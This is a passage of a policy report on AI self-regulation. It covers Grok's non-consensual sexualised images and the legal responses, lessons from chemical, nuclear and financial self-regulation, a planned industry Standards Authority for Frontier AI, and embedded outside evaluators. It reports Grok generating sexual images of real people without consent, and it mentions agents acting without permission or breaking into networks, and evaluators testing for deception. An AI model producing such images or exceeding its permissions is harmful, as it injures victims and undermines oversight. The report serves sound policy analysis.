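The case fits the weakest-link pattern, since precautions at OpenAI or Google couldn't protect anyone from images made with Grok. But it also complicates the pattern, because the big companies had probably been preventing a lot of casual abuse by refusing such requests, even if they could do little about determined abusers. Apps for making fake nudes had existed for years, and determined abusers already knew where to find them. If only they had been interested, Grok would mostly have taken users from those apps. Millions of sexualised images in little more than a week suggest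 that many people joined in because it was free, easy and one click away on a large social network.

### Payment companies

Civitai's case shows that financial pressure can work much faster than a pledge. In May 2025, Civitai lost its card-payment processor, according to the news site 404 Media. The same month, it banned models and images depicting real people, citing new laws and pressure from payment companies. Hosting models of real adults hadn't broken its Safety by Design pledge, which covers only children. Still, the processor got a clear rule from Civitai within weeks, whereas Thorn had been asking for checks on new models for months.

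The ban also pushed some of the models onto other sites. In July 2025, 404 Media found that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Payment firms have no leverage over free tools. They also aren't accountable to any particular body for whom they refuse to serve, and a cautious bank could cut off sex educators as well as abusers.

### Regulators

X responded quickly to regulators, but they have been slow to reach a decision. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026, and California began one soon after. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on 9 January and added further restrictions later that month. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* attributes the changes to this mounting pressure, and no pledge plausibly explains them instead.

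The restrictions did not fully work. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's platform. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said the people pictured hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On 14 October Ofcom announced new restrictions on Grok and moved its investigation to the stage where it decides whether X broke the law. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

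Ofcom could act because X is a social network. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* notes that many chatbots fall partly or entirely outside Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers search engines, pornography and services that let users interact. A chatbot that made the same images but sent them only to the person who asked might not have been covered.

### The Take It Down Act and other laws

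The US Take It Down Act, in force since 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A year later, platforms also became legally required to remove such an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a victim's request (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. The FTC sent reminders to at least 15 companies, including X, before the removal requirement took effect, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*.

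This gives victims a deadline that a regulator can enforce, which no pledge did. The deadline is meaningful because platforms took 2.6 days on average to remove images of children when NCMEC asked them to in 2025. The duty also covers platforms that never signed a pledge. But the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, one of the groups behind the September 2024 principles, has warned that people could abuse the removal process to get lawful material taken down.

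The Act helps only after an image exists and someone has found it. Platforms must remove only the reported image and identical copies, so a victim of the Grok episode might have had to make dozens of requests as different users posted different pictures. The removal duty covers websites and apps where users post content, so it doesn't apply to an app that makes a fake nude and sends it privately to one customer.

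Other laws target the tools used to make the images. Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce child abuse material or to give such a model to others. Developing one carries up to five years in prison. The EU's ban on generators of non-consensual intimate images fits the Grok case most closely, because a company can break it through carelessness.

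## What self-regulation did in chemicals, nuclear power and finance

AI companies' joint promises are only a few years old, but there are decades of data on self-regulation in older industries. For example, researchers can compare toxic releases from American chemical plants whose owners joined the industry's safety programme with releases from plants whose owners did not.

The chemical, nuclear and finance industries regulated themselves in different ways. Chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. The companies that run American nuclear reactors fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

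| | Responsible Care | INPO | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | Members of the chemical trade association | Every company that runs a US power reactor | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the US public, because the law requires it |
| Who checks | The companies themselves, joined by outside auditors from 2005 | INPO's staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA's own examiners |
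| Harshest penalty | Expulsion from the trade association | A report to the public regulator | Expulsion, which ends a firm's business with the public |
| What outsiders can see | Figures that members report | Almost nothing about individual plants | Disciplinary records of firms and brokers |

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of the chemical industry rose from 40 per cent in 1980 to 58 per cent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company couldn't repair its reputation alone.

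The US chemical trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required all members to take part. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices, but no limits on pollution. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and let each company decide what to reduce and by how much. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

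### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and measured how far each plant's releases were above or below that level.

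Chemical companies whose plants were dirtier than similar plants were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme. After the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. The yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

The evidence that membership made companies worse is fairly weak. In the main comparison, the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Few companies joined or left during the study, which limited what that method could detect. But none of the models showed that members improved faster.

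The industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the decade. Without a comparison group, the association could easily have credited its programme with the whole fall.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, covered a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and included 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies. They wanted to separate the effect of joining from the effect of which companies join. For instance, if companies with the hardest pollution problems tend to join, membership could look useless even if it helps.

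They solved this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure from regulators in New Jersey might lead Dow to join Responsible Care, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. Since nothing else would have changed in Louisiana, any later difference there would more plausibly come from membership. This method works only if cleaner methods don't spread from Dow's New Jersey plant to its Louisiana one.

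On average, plants whose owners joined released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners did not. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership set plants back by roughly four years. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because the draft had found no clear average effect in most of its models and an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution per employee in a few.

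The draft also shows that simply comparing members' plants with others would have been misleading. Between 1990 and 2000, air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 per cent at the others. But members seem to have started out dirtier, and dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements left to make.

### Fewer accidents

The same two researchers found that Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When the researchers instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of about 15 per cent from the same baseline.

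One likely reason for the difference between accidents and pollution is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and worries its investors, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A programme that shares good practice may therefore help companies act in their own financial interest without making them act against it.

### How membership shelters poor performers

A company with a bad record gains from belonging to the same programme as companies with good ones, because outsiders can't easily tell them apart. King and Lenox compare this to a smoke screen. After an accident, the company can also argue that it followed the industry's accepted practice. If the programme doesn't require it to improve, the company gets both benefits with little effort.

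In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King studied 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 to measure what the industry gained from Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme. Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. After Bhopal the loss rose to 1.1 per cent, and after Responsible Care began it was negligible.

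The improvement came from accidents at member companies, which no longer hurt other companies' share prices as much. Non-members' shares benefited about as much as members'. Barnett and King suggest that members had become better at explaining risks to the public, both before and after accidents. Responsible Care therefore seems to have protected the industry's reputation during years when it did not measurably reduce its members' pollution.

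### Adding outside auditors

By 2002 the association had decided to change the programme. The industry answered its critics in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) by pointing to a new management system and outside checks of a new security programme.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that Responsible Care certification began in 2005 and that every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. In 1988 laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the activities that Responsible Care originally required, and by 2002 they covered 75 per cent.

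The audits made no measurable difference to emissions or accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after certification, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, did the same for accidents at 1,136 facilities and found no significant change.

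These results don't rule out a small benefit, but they offer little evidence that outside audits alone will fix a voluntary scheme. The most likely explanation is that the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, as they do for ISO 14001, but did not hold plants to any particular level of emissions.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened reactor owners, because an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against them all. Barnett and King quote the founding chairman of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO): "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The companies set up INPO later that year.

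About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some work for INPO, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other companies. They watch crews at work and in a simulator, follow maintenance jobs and read the plant's records. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

INPO shares the ratings within the industry but not with the public. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's results by name. Executives whose plants did badly had to face people whose own businesses depended on those plants' performance. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

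Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the plant owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left soon afterwards.

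The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can't. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An executive who ignored INPO's private advice risked much harsher treatment from the NRC.

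### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American nuclear reactors became much more reliable after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which happen when a safety system detects a problem, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. No American power reactor has had as serious an accident since 1979.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, including those on training and control rooms. Operators gained experience, and owners had a strong financial reason to avoid shutdowns because idle reactors earn no revenue.

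Every reactor owner joined INPO at about the same time, so researchers have no similar American plants outside it to compare with members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this as a reason for studying chemicals instead. A researcher could still test whether plants with better INPO ratings went on to have fewer problems, but would need the ratings, which are secret. The secrecy may encourage staff to be candid with inspectors, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the inspectors' work.

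INPO and the NRC both missed damage that built up over several years of their inspections at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water.

### FINRA

A firm that buys and sells securities for the American public generally has to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which was formed in 2007 from older self-regulatory bodies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises FINRA and must approve its rules. A firm or broker punished by FINRA can appeal to the SEC.

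FINRA's by-laws require more public members than industry members on its board, so the industry members cannot outvote the public ones. Firms elect some of the industry members, and the board appoints the public members, who may still depend on the industry for information.

FINRA punishes its members far more often than the chemical association did. In 2018, it expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people from the business. In 2021, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty at the time.

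FINRA, a private body, can close a firm by expelling it. This sanction is so severe, and so close to government power, that courts have begun to limit it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

### Brokers who offend again

FINRA publishes brokers' employment histories and disciplinary records. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) used these records to study about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only serious entries as misconduct, such as criminal and regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

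About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. The difference remained among advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time, so where they worked didn't fully explain it.

About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. So about 72 in every 100 offenders kept their jobs or soon found new ones in the industry. Those who changed firms tended to join ones that already employed more offenders and were less likely to dismiss them for offending again.

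Adviser misconduct is much like a weakest-link harm, because a careful firm can dismiss a dishonest adviser, but its customers' neighbours are still at risk if a more tolerant firm hires the same person. Misconduct was more common at firms with ordinary retail customers, and in counties with more elderly and less educated people. Publishing the records didn't protect everyone, since many customers probably never looked at them.

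The study has no comparison with a similar market without FINRA, where misconduct might be worse, so it doesn't show that FINRA is useless. Egan and colleagues also found the same patterns among investment advisers registered with the SEC, so direct public regulation had not solved the problem either. Under a rule in force since 2022, FINRA can now make firms with long records of misconduct set aside money that they can't withdraw without its permission.

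### When companies police themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to study which ones kept their commitments to police themselves.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on a commitment when regulators kept a close watch on them and their competitors, and also when the facilities had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Routine inspections can have a different effect from direct threats because they give a factory a lasting reason to fix problems. A factory that signs up to placate an angry inspector may lose interest once the inspector leaves.

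Self-policing seems to work best at the facilities that give regulators least cause for concern. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) summarised an earlier paper by the same researchers, which found that self-policing was associated with fewer accidental toxic releases at facilities with clean records, but found no evidence of this at those with worse records.

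### Do these conditions hold for AI?

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, who co-wrote two of the chemical studies, lists three features of effective programmes: outside pressure, impartial checks, and a forum where members can change the rules. AI companies already have forums. The nuclear and financial cases suggest that a scheme also has to include everyone whose failures matter.

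The EU partly meets the condition of outside pressure, because the European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models. But its evaluation unit is too small to provide much of the close surveillance that helped in Short and Toffel's study. American companies face some state laws but no federal equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2026 the US government pressured developers mainly by restricting or delaying particular models. This is closer to a direct threat than to routine inspection, and promises companies make under such pressure may be less likely to last.

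AI is furthest behind on impartial checks of results. A chemical plant can report its releases in pounds, but there is no agreed unit for the damage that millions of slightly overconfident answers do to public knowledge. Auditors can confirm that a developer has a safety policy, as they confirmed that Responsible Care companies had management systems, without learning whether the harm is falling.

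The nuclear industry tracks unplanned shutdowns because serious accidents are too rare to show whether safety is improving. AI developers could similarly report how often their agents act without permission per million tasks. They would all need to look for these incidents in the same way, because otherwise the company with the best monitoring would look the most dangerous.

Self-regulation in nuclear power and finance can cover every firm, because a reactor can't move abroad and a broker needs permission to sell to Americans. A law could likewise require foreign AI developers to join a scheme before selling their services in the United States. But the law would do little about open-weight models, which people can download from developers outside the scheme.

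Peer pressure is easier to apply in AI because only a handful of companies develop the most capable models. Their chief executives could compare safety ratings in one room, as the heads of nuclear companies do. But King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear companies. AI developers compete fiercely, and an executive may accept the embarrassment of a poor safety rating to release a model before a rival. AI also has no industry-wide insurer to raise a careless developer's premiums.

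Even a well-designed scheme may work better for some AI harms than for others. A developer whose agents break into a customer's network could lose that customer and face a lawsuit, so it has its own reasons to learn from other companies' accidents. But it faces almost no consequences for its share of a cumulative harm. Responsible Care seems to have reduced accidents but not routine pollution, and a voluntary AI programme could easily have the same result.

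## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a private body to set safety standards for the most capable AI models. They based the idea on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. FINRA answers to a public agency and nearly every broker has to join it, but the three companies reportedly intend to start without government oversight.

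### From a public proposal to a private plan

The idea first got wide attention on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called on the United States to set up a standards body with federal oversight, funded mostly by AI companies. Companies would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the US market.

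Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says he proposed something similar in April and that Google adopted the structure in a June policy paper. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to start work by the end of the year, with a board made up mostly of independent members (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Elon Musk and the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the proposal. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that even David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

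Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order later failed to win enough support inside the administration.

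The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

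The rest of the plan is known only from unnamed sources. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

### What the Authority would do

The planned authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

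Common testing standards could strengthen the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own risk thresholds. If the Authority required all members to measure their models' hacking ability on the same simulated network, outsiders could at least compare the results. It would be harder to decide whether members must also adopt the same threshold.

Common rules on reporting incidents would fill a gap, since developers took anything from days to months to disclose what their agents had done in 2026. The Authority would have to avoid duplicating the reporting process the White House is designing, but it could still usefully cover near misses.

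### What is still undecided

The September plan leaves open several points that Hassabis had settled, at least in outline.

| Matter | Hassabis's proposal, July | White House plan reported in July | Plan reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Federal oversight | Supervision by the SEC | None |
| Who is covered | Any developer whose model passes certain benchmarks | Not reported | Not reported beyond the three founders |
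| Who tests the models | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Unclear | Not reported |
| Penalty for failing | Eventually, no release in the United States | Not reported | Not reported |

The definition of a frontier model affects who pays for the system and who gets a say in it. Hassabis would let the standards body choose the benchmarks and update them regularly. Thomas would start with models trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and have a public agency update the threshold. Only a handful of models on the market had reached that level in July. A good benchmark would catch an unusually efficient model that was trained with half that much computing but could hack as well as the leading companies' models, while Thomas's initial threshold would miss it.

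Thomas gives the main reason for keeping this decision away from the industry. If the definition determines who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, established companies will want to write it in their own favor. Under the September plan, there would be no public agency to stop them.

The Authority's role in testing is equally unclear. Its reported work on auditors suggests that other organisations would do much of the testing, but it could also run tests itself, as Hassabis proposed. He wanted the body eventually to write tests that developers had never seen, so that they could not train their models to pass them.

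Without a law, the Authority would have difficulty penalizing companies. FINRA can fine or expel a broker because Congress has given such bodies legal authority. Thomas explains that courts don't let private rules bind an industry unless a government agency approves them. The Authority could therefore bind only companies that had agreed to its rules, and a company that disliked a decision could probably leave. An expelled company would lose its certificate and some goodwill but could keep selling its models.

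### Five problems of design

In late July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy examined the idea in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The three are a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, a former AI adviser at the standards institute NIST and a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. They thought a body like FINRA could be reasonable but found five problems that its designers had to solve. The body they considered would report to the SEC, and most of the problems are harder to solve without government oversight.

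A body that depends on AI companies for money may treat them leniently. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies, which earned fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board by 12 to 10, but public members can come to share the industry's priorities. Thomas would require a majority of both the independent members and the industry members to approve each new independent member. That would keep out obvious company allies, but it would also let industry members block anyone they feared.

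National security poses a problem FINRA never had. A report on how a model breaks into power stations would be useful to an enemy, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. Intelligence agencies could take control of the body to protect it, but outsiders might then never learn what it had found. Without any involvement from the agencies, the body could miss dangers that only they knew about. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group of intelligence officials should supply information about threats without writing the tests. The body would publish overall ratings, give companies confidential findings, and classify the most dangerous details. A private Authority would need the government's cooperation for this, since it can't issue its own security clearances.

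The Authority's legitimacy would depend partly on allied governments and the public, who would have no vote in it. Allied governments may be reluctant to accept the judgement of a body that American companies pay for, and the public may distrust one that ignores its concerns. Kahn suggests that strict standards could still spread abroad, as many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's decisions about medicines. But the Food and Drug Administration is a public agency with the power to keep a drug off the market, while the Authority would not be a public agency or have comparable power over AI models.

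The body would also need access to models and people who could test them. Nguyen and colleagues report that in July companies granted access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. They propose that companies commit money and access together for several years, including access to models used only internally, so that neither could be quietly withdrawn. Thomas estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each. A staff of 50 would therefore cost $50 million a year in pay alone, more than three times the 2026 funding of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and about 17 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. Few other funders could pay so much, which is a good argument for industry funding.

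Even with enough money, measurement may be the hardest of the five problems. Models soon reach the top score on many benchmarks, test results often come without any estimate of their uncertainty, and companies keep changing their models. A certificate issued on 1 March may describe a model that the company replaced on 1 April. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's testing process and its continuous monitoring, and openly describe early results as provisional. That would keep certificates from going out of date, but process checks can fail to change outcomes. Auditors of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also checked processes, and researchers found no effect on emissions. The Authority would therefore also have to publish what the monitoring found.

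### Separating the rules from the tests

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the work among three separately funded groups. A standards group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and it could not take money from AI companies. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark. Independent institutions would run the tests. The authors suggest pairing a research organisation experienced in classified work, such as RAND, with a civil-liberties group, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

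For a hacking test, the standards group might decide that a model must fail to break into a defended network in at least 99 of 100 attempts. MLCommons could build the simulated network with the companies' money, and RAND could run the attempts. A company unhappy with its result could complain about the network or offer to pay for a better one, but it couldn't get the threshold lowered from 99 to 90 by threatening to withdraw its funding.

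The standards group's weak point is its funding. Nguyen and colleagues call for "neutral, non-industry money" without naming a source. Congress could provide it, but a hostile administration could then try to cut it off. Philanthropy is another option, but many donors in this field made their fortunes in technology. Thomas would instead charge the companies that rent out computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. Industry would still pay, but no single AI developer could threaten to withdraw its funding.

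The September plan, by contrast, would have one body, set up by three developers, both write the testing standards and decide who is qualified to audit them.

### Would it shut out smaller developers?

Two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he accepted the need for safeguards but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the idea. Both men run companies that compete with the planned body's founders, so their objections need checking, but their rivalry is not a reason to dismiss them.

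A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing and auditing a model cost $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses this by exempting models below the frontier, including those of most start-ups and universities. But a start-up would lose the exemption once it built a model good enough to compete with the founders, which is when it would most need the money for other things.

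Hassabis would apply the same rules to open-weight models and have developers help fix critical flaws found after release. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. A rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model would sound neutral but effectively ban open-weight frontier models.

An exemption for open-weight models would leave the largest gap in protection against weakest-link harms. Thomas proposes a public registry of approved open-weight models, tested at public expense. Businesses that deploy the models would be responsible for following the rules. This would lower costs for the models' developers, but under his plan the deploying businesses would have no part in running the industry body.

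A voluntary Authority couldn't legally keep anyone out of the market, but it could do so in practice if large customers, insurers or the government began to buy only certified models. Thomas suggests using federal purchasing this way, with the rules first submitted to CAISI for approval, and expects companies that join early to have an advantage in setting lasting norms. The objection is therefore plausible, although there is no evidence yet that the founders intend to exclude anyone. They could answer much of it by letting an outside body choose the threshold and giving smaller and open-weight developers elected seats on the board.

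An open alternative already exists. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society groups in June to help write a US standard on managing frontier AI risks. This process may be slower. Drawing on 50 expert interviews, *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* concluded that traditional standards bodies should stick to well-established issues and leave the frontier to others. A new body seems necessary for tests that may need updating every few months, but that doesn't mean only three companies should found it.

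### Is self-policing strong enough?

Responding to the July proposal, Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them compulsory, along with independent audits. That proposal included a compulsory stage, but the September plan has no supervisor that could carry out such a stage. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

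Even legal powers don't guarantee strict enforcement. Kahn cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labelled no brokers as "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The Authority would have weaker powers than FINRA and far fewer members to fund it. If three companies funded it equally, a harsh decision that drove one away would cut its budget by a third.

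The Authority's membership may be as big a problem as its powers. The three founders already had the three best overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index of AI safety. If xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers stay out, the Authority will mostly supervise the companies that needed it least, even if the founders agree on better tests.

The founders still have a reasonable case. The White House couldn't agree on an order, and its improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that summer had given developers no standard to follow. A private body could agree on test methods in months, and Congress could later make them compulsory. Common rules would also reduce the disadvantage a careful company faces against less careful competitors. Hassabis suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

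This case is strongest for shared tests and incident reports, which are useful even among three companies. It is much weaker for a slowdown, because an agreement to slow down could break antitrust law and any one company could gain by ignoring it. Thomas wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception and make membership compulsory. He suggests that until then, the president could protect a voluntary version by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements between companies. Both options would bring back the government involvement that the September plan leaves out.

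Others would give government the leading role from the start. Amodei has called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration with the power to block unsafe models, even though Anthropic is helping to plan the private body. ARI, a Washington advocacy group, has published a blueprint in which outside organisations assist the government but never replace it as regulator. Thomas replies that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same speed and expertise, but in practice doesn't let agencies pay engineers $1 million a year.

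### Jobs, privacy and inequality

None of the reported functions explicitly covers jobs, privacy or inequality. The tests Hassabis lists are mainly for hacking, biological threats and deceptive AI agents. The main exception is watermarking AI-made images, which addresses a cumulative harm. He acknowledges that AI will raise large economic questions, but leaves those to society as a whole. The hiring models that rejected the same applicants at several employers would probably fall outside the Authority's work too, because they aren't frontier models.

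Nguyen and colleagues propose giving public-interest groups seats in the new body and protecting some funding for studies of effects on people's rights. Privacy would be the easiest to start with, since a tester can check whether a model reveals personal details from its training data. Nobody can test for job losses in a 30-day review, because those losses depend on how employers later use the model.

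If members reported in a common format how much work their models did in each occupation, the Authority could publish combined figures each year, which no single company could do alone. Economists could then compare the figures with changes in employment and pay. The companies would be exposing commercially valuable information, and antitrust lawyers would want someone independent to combine the figures, but government statistical offices already handle similar data from competing firms.

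### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While the plan was taking shape, two of the founding companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that has reviewed its risk reports, in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). OpenAI described agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

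| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| Limits | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

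Anthropic's arrangement seems deeper and OpenAI's broader. An evaluator with an employee's access may find a problem nobody thought to ask about, which is less likely when a company has agreed the scope in advance. But Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so much depends on METR. OpenAI's four organisations have different skills. For example, Apollo Research tests models for deception, while Goodfire studies what happens inside them.

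The limits on publication matter most when the findings are bad. OpenAI's right to redact "confidential" information could let it hide a working attack method, which would protect the public, or how often the attack succeeded, which would mainly protect the company. OpenAI can also request, but not require, a delay of a few weeks, which could mean that a warning appears after the model's release.

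Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The two groups have similar access, but bank examiners work for a public agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR can only advise Anthropic and publish what it finds. No law requires either company to keep its evaluators.

The Authority could make these arrangements more durable by requiring every member to admit evaluators on the same terms. But its planned power to certify auditors could also weaken the arrangements. An evaluator that published a damaging report about OpenAI might later need a certificate from a body that OpenAI helps to fund and run. A safer design would have the Authority assign and pay auditors centrally, as in the pollution experiment in Gujarat.
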